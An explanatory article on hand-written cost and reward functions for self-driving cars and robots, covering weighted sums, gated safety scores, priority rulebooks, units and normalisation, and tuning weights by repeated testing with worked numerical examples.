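# Hand-designed cost functions: choosing the terms, tuning the weights by testing, and what happens in new scenarios

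## What a cost function does and why engineers write one by hand

A cost function is a formula that gives each possible course of action a number. A machine that plans or learns searches for the course of action with the lowest number and takes it. Many robots and self-driving cars choose their movements this way. Sometimes the formula comes with the problem, as when a trading program has to maximize profit. For most physical tasks it doesn't, so an engineer has to write one. The engineer picks measurable properties of behaviour, gives each a weight, runs the system, and adjusts the weights until the behaviour looks right.

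Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a van unloading in a narrow street, with a pedestrian standing next to the van. The car can wait, or it can pull out and pass. A scenario is a situation like this one, including its surroundings, starting state and available options. Features are the measured properties that enter the cost function; here they might be the delay and the distance to the pedestrian. Each feature has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how much one unit of the feature counts. The optimiser is the software that searches for the lowest cost. It may be a planner, which computes a path from a model of the street, or a learning algorithm, which improves by trial and error. Some fields instead write a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed, so the system tries to make it large.

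The written cost function only approximates the intended objective, which is what the designers want from the car. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) calls the written function the proxy reward and the intended objective the true reward.

### The linear form

Most hand-written functions are weighted sums:

C = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wn·fn

Here f1 to fn are the features and w1 to wn are their weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the same form for a reward. Its driving features include whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights represent how the designer would trade one feature against another.

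For the car behind the van, f1 is the delay in seconds, and f2 is the number of metres by which the car's clearance from the pedestrian falls short of two metres. Passing delays the car by 4 seconds and leaves 1.5 metres of clearance, so f2 is 0.5. Waiting delays it by 12 seconds, and f2 is 0. The weight on f1 is 1, and the table gives the result for two weights on f2.

| Option | Delay (s) | Shortfall (m) | Cost with a shortfall weight of 10 | Cost with a shortfall weight of 20 |
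|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 4 | 0.5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| Wait | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

With a weight of 10, the optimiser picks passing, because passing costs 9 and waiting costs 12. With a weight of 20, it picks waiting. The choice switches at a weight of 16, where both options cost 12. At that weight, one metre of lost clearance adds as much to the cost as 16 seconds of delay.

Multiplying both weights by a hundred raises the cost of passing from 9 to 900 and the cost of waiting from 12 to 1,200, so the car still passes. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which of two options has the lower cost. Only the ratios between the weights affect the choice, so a function with n weights has only n − 1 numbers to set. Abbeel and Ng cap the total size of their weights at 1 to keep the rewards within bounds, and this still allows every ranking of behaviours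 that larger weights could produce.

The ratios also have units. In the example the ratio is in seconds per metre, so if an engineer measures delay in minutes instead, its weight has to go from 1 to 60 for the car to behave as before. Delay is then no more important than it was, even though its weight is 60 and the clearance weight is still 10. Raw weights are a poor guide to what a cost function favours unless the reader also knows the units and usual range of each feature.

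This argument assumes that the optimiser always takes the lowest-cost option, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the robot as only approximately optimal. In their model, the probability of a course of action is proportional to the exponential of its reward, which here is the negative of its cost. Then costs of 9 and 12 make the car pass about 95% of the time, and dividing both weights by ten reduces that to about 57%. Passing is still the more likely choice, but the scale of the weights now affects how reliably the system makes it.

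### Why the weights do not follow from the goal

Even a clear statement of the goal leaves the weights unsettled. Suppose engineers take a goal that almost everybody accepts, that a car should not harm anyone, and write it literally as a cost function with a single feature, expected harm. Every trip carries some risk of harm, if only because other people on the road make mistakes, while a car that stays parked carries practically none. An optimiser that correctly minimises this function will therefore always keep the car parked.

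That car wouldn't be useful, so the designers add a second feature that measures progress toward the destination. They then have to decide how much added risk a given amount of progress is worth.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, show how to calculate the rate that a given function contains. They compare a drive that ends in a crash halfway, a car that stays where it was last parked, and a drive that reaches its destination. Any sensible function ranks the crash lowest and the arrival highest. Write G for the score of each, with higher meaning better. There is then some probability p of arriving at which setting out scores the same, on average, as staying put:

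G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

This p is the indifference point. The function favours driving if the car's real chance of arriving is above p and staying parked if it is below. Knox and colleagues note that people do something similar when they refuse to drive in severe weather.

Suppose a parked car scores 0, an arrival scores 1 and a crash scores −999. The equation then gives p = 0.999, so the function accepts up to one crash in every thousand trips. If the crash score is −99,999 instead, it accepts up to one in a hundred thousand. The goal "get there safely" doesn't determine which rate is right. But any finite crash score implies some acceptable crash rate, whether or not the designer worked it out, and the rates implied by published driving rewards are often alarming.

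A very large crash penalty can prevent a car from learning to drive. In reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns by trying actions and collecting reward, the car starts out as a terrible driver. If the penalty is very large, the algorithm can correctly learn that driving at its current skill level is not worth the risk. The car then stops moving and never gets the practice it needs to improve. Designers therefore have a practical reason to set the penalty lower than they believe it should be. Knox and colleagues do not accept this as a reason to lower the final penalty. They suggest starting with a better driver, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. That seems right, because how much a crash matters should not depend on how well the car can currently drive.

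How much of one goal to trade for another also depends on whose interests count. Knox and colleagues include passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives, and they expect the proper balance to vary by region. An engineer who sets a weight chooses a balance among these interests, at least until the weight is changed.

A person can be good at a task without knowing what weights to use in a cost function for it. Abbeel and Ng say that people driving on a highway balance following distance, pedestrians, the curb, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and a dislike of frequent lane changes. They can drive competently but do not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. The goal is easy to state in English (they offer "personal happiness" as a candidate) but hard to turn into a formula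 over things that a computer can measure.

Weights are harder to choose when the terms have different units. TU Delft's *Multi-objective optimization*, a chapter of an online course book, advises that a weighted sum of two objectives generally requires them to have comparable units. A weight can in principle convert any unit into any other, as in the example of seconds and metres above, but somebody still has to find the conversion rate. Knox and colleagues give the example of obeying the law. The penalties for breaking it include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and perhaps time in prison, and there is no obvious way to add these together.

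Knox and colleagues propose money as a common unit. If every feature is in dollars, the terms can be added without weights. A price already exists for the hardest feature to value, the risk of death. Government agencies use a "value of statistical life", derived from the worth of small reductions in that risk, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. At that price, removing a one-in-a-million chance of a death is worth $11.60, which a cost function can weigh against fuel or a late arrival. The prices still determine the trade-offs, as weights would, but other people have at least debated them in public. Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had used such a function as the objective for automated driving.

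### Why engineers write one anyway

Engineers write cost functions by hand despite these difficulties because the main alternative, specifying the behaviour directly with a rule for every situation, is usually worse. For the car behind the van, the rules would have to specify when to pull out for every width of street, every position of the pedestrian and every likely waiting time. The two-feature formula covers all of those cases in one line and leaves the details to the optimiser. Abbeel and Ng argue more generally that writing down a reward is often easier than writing down the best behaviour. They describe reinforcement learning as a field built on the assumption that the reward function is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task.

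Replaying a good example does not work for driving either, because a recorded trajectory fits the traffic it was recorded in, and traffic is different every time. Abbeel and Ng propose using recorded drives to infer the weights behind them instead. This removes part of the manual work, but Knox and colleagues point out that such methods have traditionally assumed that somebody has already chosen the features.

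Hand-written cost functions are common where a machine has to choose among many possible movements. Control engineers use them to decide how hard to steer or brake from moment to moment. Motion planners, which compute paths for robots and vehicles, use them to find a route across a space and to smooth the path locally. *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation*, a paper on a robotic car, reports that good results in motion planning typically require engineers to set the trade-offs between the terms carefully by hand. In reinforcement learning, the same formula serves as the reward.

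Different fields use different terms for a course of action and its total score. In reinforcement learning, a course of action is a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The system collects a reward at each step, and the sum of these rewards is the return. Knox and colleagues match the other fields' terms to "trajectory" and "return".

| Field | Score for a whole course of action | Score for a single step |
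|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | return | reward |
| Motion planning | cost, times −1 | cost, times −1 |
| Control theory | cost, times −1 | cost, times −1 |
| Evolutionary algorithms | fitness | no standard term |
| Utility theory | utility | no standard term |
| Mathematical optimisation | objective | no standard term |

The match is not perfect. Fitness, for instance, usually belongs to a policy (a rule that maps each situation to an action) rather than to a single run. An objective may be maximised or minimised, depending on the problem; for the standard minimisation problem, Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* uses "objective" and "cost function" for the same thing. For most purposes, one can translate by flipping the sign, so a planner's cost of 10 is a learning algorithm's reward of −10. A mistake in the weights has the same effect in either notation.

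### From the tested scenarios to the rest

If the designers think the car behind the van was right to pass, since 1.5 metres is a reasonable gap at low speed, they keep the shortfall weight of 10 because it produces that behaviour.

A week later the car meets another van, in a tighter street. Waiting would take 30 seconds. Passing would again take 4, but the car would come within 20 centimetres of a pedestrian, a shortfall of 1.8 metres. With the same weights, waiting costs 30 and passing costs 4 + 18 = 22, so the car passes. The optimiser has correctly minimised the formula that passed the first test. A weight of 15 would have made the car wait in the second street, because passing would have cost 31. In the first street the car would still have passed, at a cost of 11.5 against 12 for waiting. Since the car passes there with either weight, the first test could not reveal the difference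 between them.

A missing feature can do the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects lawns and dirt paths, and writes a reward with those in mind. The robot then comes to lava. Its terrain classifier has never met lava and produces a meaningless label, the reward for driving across becomes arbitrary, and the robot may go straight in. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to exactly the same behaviour in all of Alice's lava-free tests. (Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one.)

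Abbeel and Ng report that engineers often tweak a reward by hand until they get the behaviour they want. Knox and colleagues warn that this process can overfit the reward to the context of the tests, with unknown effects when the system runs in other contexts. When designers judge the weights by behaviour in some scenarios, it is unclear how well those weights will work in others.

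## Choosing the features and the form of the function

Before engineers can tune any weights, they have to decide what to measure and how to combine the measurements into one number. Both decisions limit what tuning can do. If no feature in the function responds to ice, no set of weights will make the car slow down for it. Some forms of the function let the car trade safety for speed whatever the weights are, while others rule out that trade.

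### A trajectory cost, term by term

*Optimal Trajectory Generation for Dynamic Street Scenarios in a Frenet Frame* (Werling, Ziegler and colleagues, 2010) describes a classic planner for highway driving. A Frenet frame gives the car's position relative to the road as s, the distance travelled along the centre line, and d, the sideways offset from it. Ten times a second, the planner generates many candidate trajectories that end at different offsets after different times, then chooses the lowest-cost one that the car can safely drive.

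The cost of a sideways movement has three terms:

Clat = kj·J + kt·T + kd·d1²

J measures discomfort by adding up the squared jerk over the whole movement. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. T is the duration of the movement in seconds. Without it, the slowest return to the lane would always have the lowest cost. The last term penalises d1, the offset at the end of the movement, because a car could otherwise avoid all jerk by never returning to its lane.

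The cost of movement along the road, Clon, also starts with jerk and duration, but its last term depends on the task. For following, merging and stopping, it is the squared distance from a target position. A following car's target lies behind the leading car by a fixed distance plus a fixed time gap. If there is nothing ahead, the last term is the squared difference from a desired speed. The planner adds the two costs with another pair of weights:

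C = klat·Clat + klon·Clon

A lane change shows the trade-off between jerk and duration. Suppose the car starts 3.5 metres from the line and ends on it, with no sideways speed or acceleration at either end. For the smoothest such movement, J is 8,820/T⁵. The table shows results for kj = 1 and two values of kt.

| Duration (s) | J | Cost with kt = 1 | Cost with kt = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.3 | 39.3 | 66.3 |
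| 4 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 48.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 52.8 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 61.1 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 70.5 |

With the lower time weight the car takes 6 seconds to change lanes, and with the higher one it takes 4.

Werling and colleagues chose this form partly for mathematical convenience. They prove that for any cost made up of squared jerk, a function of the duration and a function of the end position, the best movement is a quintic polynomial (a curve with powers of time up to the fifth), so the planner only has to search among quintics. When it replans a moment later, the rest of the old plan is still the best one, so the car does not keep switching between slightly different plans. This consistency was their main criterion for the cost, although they also required the lowest-cost trajectories to resemble the driving they wanted.

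The sum has no term for obstacles. The planner discards any trajectory that hits something, accelerates too hard or turns too tightly. Werling and colleagues avoided penalties for coming near obstacles because such terms "tend to lead to complex parameter adjustments as well as unpredictable behavior". Instead, the collision check adds a safety margin to the car's outline and widens it slightly for later moments in the trajectory, so that the car doesn't pass obstacles unnecessarily closely.

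The remaining weights still strongly affect how the car drives. In a simulated highway test, Werling and colleagues set the desired speed 5 metres per second above the traffic. When klat and klon were about equal, the car stayed behind the vehicle in front. When klat was much smaller, the cost function penalised sideways movement much less than losing speed, so the car overtook slower vehicles and sometimes drove in a way the researchers call reckless. Trajectories had to pass the same collision check with both settings. The researchers had switched off the software layer that normally keeps the car out of such situations, so the test shows the effect of the ratio but gives little evidence of how the complete system would drive.

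### Safety scores that multiply the rest

A gated function handles safety by multiplication. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, use one to grade planners on recordings of rare and difficult traffic situations. The planner proposes the car's next five seconds, and the score compares this proposal with the map, the recorded movements of other road users and what the human driver did. Higher is better:

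Score = NC · DA · (0.3·EP + 0.2·Comf + 0.5·HL)

| Term | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC | Collisions that the car causes | 1 for none, 0.5 for hitting a static object such as a cone, 0 for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist |
| DA | Staying on the drivable area | 1 or 0 |
| EP | Progress, as a share of the human driver's | 0 to 1 |
| Comf | Acceleration, jerk and turning within fixed limits | 1 or 0 |
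| HL | Distance between the planned endpoint and the human's | 1 up to 1 metre, falling smoothly to 0 at 8 metres |

Suppose the human covers 40 metres. A planned trajectory covers 36 metres, stays comfortable, hits nothing and ends 4.5 metres from the human's endpoint. Then EP is 0.9, Comf is 1 and HL is 0.5, so the score is 0.27 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.72, or 72 on the 0 to 100 scale that Huang and colleagues report. If the same trajectory clips a cone, NC falls to 0.5, which halves the score to 36. If it hits a pedestrian, the score is 0 regardless of EP, Comf and HL.

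With the partial score of 0.5, a car can sometimes make up for a collision by scoring well on other terms. A cautious car that covers 16 metres without touching anything gets 0.12 for progress, 0.2 for comfort and nothing for human-likeness. Its total score is 32, which is lower than the 36 of the car that hit the cone. A car that never moves still gets 20 for comfort.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) gives the car a score of zero unless it reaches its goal, stays on the road and causes no collision. If it meets all three conditions, its score depends on comfort (weight 0.2), lane alignment (0.5) and centring (0.3).

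Huang and colleagues gave human-likeness the largest weight because good driving in unusual situations depends heavily on context, and the recorded human drive is their most informative reference. They acknowledge that one recorded drive does not cover every safe alternative. A planner that safely goes around the other side of an obstacle can lose up to half its score.

They also checked how much their results depend on the weights. They had trained six versions of one driving model on the same recorded drives, changing only the written reasoning that accompanied them. Some versions learned from spatial descriptions, some from explanations of the driver's decisions, and some also from judgements of what else the driver could have done. The table gives the scores of four versions under five weightings, averaged over three training runs.

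| Weights (progress / comfort / human-likeness) | No reasoning | Decisions | Spatial + decisions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 / 0.20 / 0.50 (default) | 64.52 | 71.51 | 71.19 | 72.86 |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 70.15 | 76.68 | 76.58 | 78.04 |
| 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.30 | 69.68 | 76.41 | 76.43 | 77.87 |
| 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 74.43 | 80.53 | 80.50 | 81.82 |
| 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.60 | 61.94 | 69.06 | 68.57 | 70.36 |

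The version with all three kinds of reasoning comes first under every weighting, and the version with none comes last. The two in the middle swap places when progress gets half the weight, but the gap is then only 0.02 points, and their scores vary by 0.3 points or more between training runs. They also swap without any change of weights. In the paper's headline results, which use the default weights, the spatial-and-decisions version leads 71.63 to 70.91. The order of such close variants is therefore very weak evidence of which is better. The large differences are more stable, at least across these five weightings, all of which keep the gates.

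Moving weight to comfort raises every score in the table because almost every trajectory passes the comfort test (99.7% for the full model). A larger comfort weight therefore adds nearly the same amount to each version's score, and a term can only change a ranking if the options differ on it.

### Scoring simulated proposals

A planner can also use a gated score to decide how to drive. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a planner, called PDM-Closed, for nuPlan, a driving simulator and benchmark made from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic.

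PDM-Closed starts from the Intelligent Driver Model, an older formula for following the car in front. A car using this formula accelerates until it nears a target speed or gets too close to the next vehicle. Dauner and colleagues found that no single target speed suited every scenario, because a given value produced either aggressive driving or too little progress. Their planner therefore tries several:

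1. It finds the centre line of the route and predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
2. It generates proposals for five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and three sideways positions: on the centre line and one metre to either side. That makes 15 proposals.
3. It simulates each proposal for four seconds, including the errors that the car's controller would make in following it.
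4. It scores the simulated drives on traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best.
5. If even the best one would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

PDM-Closed chooses its trajectories with nearly the same formula that the nuPlan benchmark uses to grade them. The benchmark multiplies a weighted average of time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort by penalties for causing collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving the wrong way and failing to make progress. PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 in simulation with reactive traffic, against 77 for the Intelligent Driver Model alone. Some of that gain may come from the similarity between the two formulas.

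The scoring function compares only 15 proposals. None of them is a lane change, so no choice of weights could produce one. Distelzweig and colleagues observe that the planner tends to be overly conservative as a result. When the gates reduce all 15 scores to zero, the score cannot identify the least bad proposal, so their own planner hands control to a learned driving policy.

### Exchange rates in a plain sum

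A plain sum has no gates, so a large enough saving on one term can outweigh any violation on another. In the example of the car behind the van, with weights of 1 on delay and 10 on the clearance shortfall, touching the pedestrian means a shortfall of two metres, which costs 20. Passing takes 4 seconds, so the total cost is 24. If waiting would take 25 seconds, the optimiser chooses the path that touches the pedestrian. Raising the clearance weight to 100 raises the waiting time at which this happens from 24 seconds to 204, but a long enough wait still exceeds it.

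Dividing one coefficient by another shows how a reward trades off two terms, provided their units are given. Suppose a reward gives 1 for progress and subtracts 20 for a collision. If the 1 is for each metre, a collision cancels the reward for 20 metres of progress, or about four car lengths. If the 1 is for completing the whole route, a collision cancels the reward for 20 successful trips. If the collision also ends the drive, the car loses all the reward it could have collected afterwards, so the total loss is greater than 20.

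A description in words doesn't specify how the terms of a reward weigh against each other. For example, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which trains driving policies against deliberately difficult traffic, describes a reward that encourages route completion and speed tracking and imposes heavy penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Whether a penalty is heavy depends on how much progress a car can gain by risking it.

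### Constraints, caps and priorities

Engineers have several ways to prevent such trades in a sum. The table shows some of them applied to the two streets from the earlier example. Passing left a shortfall of 0.5 metres in the original street and 1.8 metres in the tighter one.

| Form of the function | Original street | Tighter street |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Pass (9 against 12) | Pass (22 against 30) |
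| Weighted sum, with shortfalls above 1 metre forbidden | Pass (9 against 12) | Wait |
| Weighted sum, with delay counted only up to 20 seconds | Pass (9 against 12) | Wait (22 against 20) |
| Clearance ranked above delay | Wait | Wait |

A hard constraint, like the one in the second row, removes the forbidden options before the optimiser compares costs. Its main advantage is that later changes to the weights cannot undo it. But the engineer still has to choose a threshold, and if that threshold is 1 metre, the optimiser treats a shortfall of 0.99 metres as an ordinary cost and one of 1.01 metres as unacceptable. A constraint also doesn't help the optimiser choose between options when all of them break it. A gate that multiplies by zero has the same advantage and drawbacks.

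A cap limits how much a term can add to the total cost. If the delay term is capped at 20, the car will wait rather than commit a violation that adds more than 20. But the function scores all delays beyond the cap the same, so the car may wait indefinitely behind a parked van. Capping a term that measures harm is more dangerous. In the example, the clearance shortfall can never exceed two metres, so the function penalizes hitting the pedestrian at speed no more than brushing their sleeve.

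A priority ordering ranks requirements instead of weighting them, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, describes a version they developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement, with zero for full compliance, and a rulebook ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better. When the ranking is complete, the top rule decides between two outcomes, and each lower rule matters only if they tie on all the rules above it.

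The ranking does not have to be complete. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. It can stay blocked, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. The rulebook ranks the rule against being blocked highest and the preference for a short path lowest, but it does not initially rank lane keeping against clearance. Both ways of passing therefore rank above staying blocked, but neither ranks above the other. The car squeezes past if a developer then ranks lane keeping higher, and crosses the boundary if the developer ranks clearance higher. Censi and colleagues consider the initial gap useful because it leaves developers free to choose where the specification has no preference.

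Censi and colleagues also tested what the ranking does when the car cannot avoid a collision. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when its planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one of them in the opposite lane. At the permitted braking rate, the car would have needed almost 13 metres to stop. With a single rule against collisions, based on impact speed, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When a rule against collisions in which the car would be at fault ranked above the general one, the planner kept the car in its lane, even though the impact would be faster. People could reasonably object to either choice, but they can see which priority produced it. Censi and colleagues would ideally like national regulations, informed by public debate, to set such priorities.

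Ranking also has a drawback, shown in the last row of the table. If any loss of clearance outranks any delay, the car waits even in the original street, where 1.5 metres of room was acceptable. Worse, a rule that minimises expected harm and outranks progress would keep the car parked, as the single-feature function did earlier. Engineers can soften a rule by counting violations only beyond a threshold, and Censi and colleagues also allow weighted sums of rules with equal rank. However, someone then has to choose numbers again, either the threshold or the weights.

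Designers need to choose the measure inside each rule as carefully as they rank the rules. A speed-limit rule that gives 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise provides no reason to slow down once the car has broken the limit. Censi and colleagues prefer to measure the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed.

Practical driving functions often mix these forms. Werling and colleagues use a constraint for collisions, and nuPlan and the two 2026 benchmarks use gates, but all of them use weighted sums for things like comfort and progress. This seems sensible, since few people would object to trading a little comfort for a little time.

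### Units and normalisation

A change of units changes the effective weights, as with seconds and minutes earlier, and squared terms magnify the effect. In the lane-change example with kt = 10, the car took 4 seconds. Suppose a programmer switches the software from metres to feet but keeps the same weights. A metre is 3.28 feet, so J becomes 10.76 times as large, while the duration term stays the same. The total cost is now about 133 for a 4-second lane change and about 72 for a 6-second one, so the car takes 6 seconds to change lanes.

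Engineers can prevent this by normalising each feature, which means dividing it by a reference value in the same units. Distelzweig and colleagues do so in a formula for selecting difficult scenarios. Each term has the form w·min(c/τ, 1), where c is a measured quantity, such as the number of nearby vehicles, and τ is the value at which the term reaches its cap. If c is a distance, switching from metres to feet multiplies c and τ by the same factor, so the result doesn't change.

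The reference value then acts as part of the weight. Below the cap, each unit of c adds w/τ to the total, so halving τ has the same effect as doubling w. The limits in the nuReasoning score work similarly. If human-likeness fell to zero at 15 metres instead of 8, the collision-free trajectory from the earlier example would score 89 instead of 72 with the same published weights.

A reference value can also vary between scenarios. The nuReasoning score divides progress by the distance the human driver covered. In a recording where the human covered 10 metres, each metre of progress adds 0.03 to the score. Failing the comfort test lowers the score by 0.2, which cancels out about 7 metres of progress. Where the human covered 60 metres, each metre adds only 0.005, so the same failure cancels out 40 metres.

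## Setting the weights by repeated testing

Once engineers have chosen the terms, they usually set the weights in a loop:

1. Guess a set of starting weights.
2. Run the system in a scenario.
3. Inspect what it does.
4. Change a weight, or add a term if changing the weights does not help.
5. Rerun the earlier scenarios, in case the change broke one of them.
6. Stop when the behaviour is acceptable.

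Even experts commonly use this kind of trial and error. Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 11 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019), from a course at Lund University, teaches that design specifications rarely lead directly to a cost function, so the designer usually has to tune it.

### The starting guess

Control engineers have a formula for the first step when they use the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method for holding a machine near a target state. An LQR cost adds up the squares of the machine's deviations from the target and of its control inputs, such as motor voltage, each with its own weight. If the machine's dynamics are linear, a computer can solve directly for the controller with the lowest cost, so trying new weights takes very little time.

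The formula is Bryson's rule, which *Modeling and Simulation of an Active Car Suspension* (2025) uses to set its weights:

weight = 1 / (largest acceptable value)²

Suppose a cruise controller may let the gap to the next car drift by up to 5 metres and may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. The weights are then 1/25 = 0.04 on the squared gap error and 1/4 = 0.25 on the squared acceleration. This normalises the terms, so each equals 1 when its quantity reaches its limit, whatever the units.

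Bryson's rule treats all the limits as equally bad to reach, but designers often consider some worse than others. *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis* (2026) describes a controller that balances a two-wheeled inverted pendulum. Its designers started from Bryson's rule, then multiplied the four state weights by 10, 5, 50 and 0.1 and the weight on motor voltage by 250. The largest multiplier is 2,500 times the smallest. They explain only that they wanted to prioritise some states while balancing performance against control effort.

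### Inspecting the behaviour and changing the function

The Lund lecture gives an example with two masses joined by a spring. A motor pushes the first mass, and the controller has to bring the second back to its resting position after a disturbance. In the table, y is the second mass's position, v is its speed and u is the motor's force. The ranges come from the lecture's plots.

| Version | Cost at each moment | Force stays within | Position stays within | Lecture's verdict |
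|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y² + u² | 30 | 0.03 | Too fast, control too aggressive |
| 2 | y² + 100u² | 6 | 0.15 | Good speed, needs better damping |
| 3 | y² + 0.1v² + 100u² | 10 | 0.08 | Better damping, but more aggressive control |

Version 2 changes a weight, and version 3 adds a term. Both changes follow rules of thumb from the same lecture, which are to raise the weight on the inputs if the control is too aggressive and to penalise a quantity's rate of change if that quantity swings too much. The example ends with version 3, although the lecture still includes a criticism of it. The example sets no limit for the force or the swing, so the designer has to decide from the plots whether version 3 is good enough.

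*Enhanced Predictive Ratio Control of Interacting Systems* (2013) gives a more definite procedure for two processes whose outputs have to stay in proportion. The designer first lowers the weight on control effort as far as possible without causing overshoot or exceeding the input limits, then raises a weight that makes the two response rates match, and then raises another if some error remains. The choice of ratio weights still depends on whether the designer cares more about the largest error or about how quickly the error disappears.

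### Deciding when to stop

Designers can't use a low cost as the sign to stop tuning, because changing the weights also changes what the cost measures. For example, halving every weight in an LQR controller halves the cost but leaves the controller's behaviour the same. *LQR based improved discrete PID controller design* (2013) notes that LQR minimises the cost for any choice of weights, but that the machine may still respond poorly.

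The designer therefore has to judge by something outside the formula, such as a plot, a video, a count of hard-braking events or how a test ride feels. In his lecture notes, *Control Theory*, Mirkin warns students that "no performance index can reflect all our requirements". He treats optimisation as a design tool and points out that every controller, even one that makes no sense, is optimal for some cost function.

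Designers usually stop adjusting the weights when the behaviour looks satisfactory. If they could write down exactly what "satisfactory" means, that definition would be a strong candidate for the cost function.

Numerical limits can make the judgement less subjective. Tewari (2002), in *Modern Control Design*, sets limits for a flexible bomber aircraft that starts with a pitch rate of 0.1 radians per second. The overshoot must be less than 2 metres per second squared in vertical acceleration and 0.03 radians per second in pitch rate. The aircraft must settle within 5 seconds, and neither control surface may move more than 0.1 radians. Tewari finds weights that meet all these limits "after some trial and error". Anyone can check that the weights meet the limits, but the test covers only one starting disturbance, and many other weights might also pass it.

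A change in the machine can also require new weights. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) gives the example of a damaged actuator, where an engineer who knew about the damage would raise the penalty on using that actuator. The paper shows how software could update the weights as it learns about the machine, though someone would still have to write the function that maps the machine's estimated properties to weights.

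### Rerunning the old scenarios

Each weight applies in every scenario, so changing a weight to fix the behavior in one scenario can break it in another. Software engineers rerun old tests after each change for the same reason, and call this regression testing.

Here is a constructed example. The cost is T + a·P, where T is the delay in seconds, P is a score for closeness to people and a is the weight to be set. The designer has two scenarios:

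- **Parked car.** The car can pass (T = 0, P = 0.2) or wait (T = 10, P = 0). The designer wants it to pass.
- **Pedestrian at the kerb.** The car can pass fast (T = 0, P = 1.0) or slowly (T = 3, P = 0.5). The designer wants it to pass slowly.

| Weight a | Parked car: pass / wait | Pedestrian: fast / slowly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 / 10 | 1 / 3.5 | Passes the pedestrian too fast |
| 60 | 12 / 10 | 60 / 33 | Waits behind the parked car |
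| 10 | 2 / 10 | 10 / 8 | Correct in both |

Suppose the designer starts with a = 1 and tests only the parked-car scenario. The car passes the parked car, as it should. The designer then adds the pedestrian scenario, sees the car rush past the pedestrian, and raises the weight to 60. That fixes the new scenario, but the car now waits behind the parked car. The designer would miss this without retesting the first scenario. A weight of 10 works in both.

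The costs set the exact limits on a. The car passes the parked car if 0.2a is less than 10, so a must be below 50. It slows down for the pedestrian if 3 + 0.5a is less than a, so a must be above 6. Every value between 6 and 50 gives the same choices in these two scenarios, but different values in that range may give different choices in a new one.

Sometimes no single weight works for every scenario. Suppose the designer adds a scenario where a parked bus hides a crossing, and wants the car to creep past. Creeping has T = 7 and P = 0, while driving past at normal speed has T = 0 and P = 0.1, because nobody is visible nearby. The car will creep only if a is above 70, which would make it wait behind the parked car again. The designer needs another term, such as b·H, where H is 1 if the car drives past a hidden crossing at normal speed and 0 otherwise. With a = 10, driving past now costs 1 +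 b and creeping costs 7, so any b above 6 works. H is 0 for every option in the two older scenarios, so adding the term cannot change their results.

Regression testing takes more effort as the collection of scenarios grows. After changing a weight, a designer using a planner only has to rerun the simulations, but one using reinforcement learning first has to retrain the agent on the changed reward. Two training runs on the same reward can also produce agents that behave differently.

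### Letting software search for the weights

Software can run most of this loop if somebody supplies a way to score the resulting behaviour. It then tries different weights and keeps those that score best.

**Random search** draws each weight from a range, runs the system and repeats until it reaches a set limit. Suppose the designer of the two-scenario example knows only that a lies between 0.1 and 1,000, and draws values so that every tenfold range is equally likely. The acceptable values, from 6 to 50, cover 23% of that scale. Ten draws take 20 runs and have a 93% chance of including at least one acceptable value. The method is much less efficient with more weights. If five weights each have an acceptable range of that width, and the ranges do not depend on each other, only about one draw in 1,500 gets all five right. However, the runs are independent, so many computers can do them at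 once.

**Bayesian optimisation** uses the results so far to choose the next weights. After a few initial runs, it fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, that predicts the score of untried weights and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries weights whose predicted scores are promising or very uncertain, and refits the model with the result. This suits experiments that are slow or that wear out hardware, because when there are only a handful of weights, it can often find good values in tens of runs. It tends to work less well with many weights.

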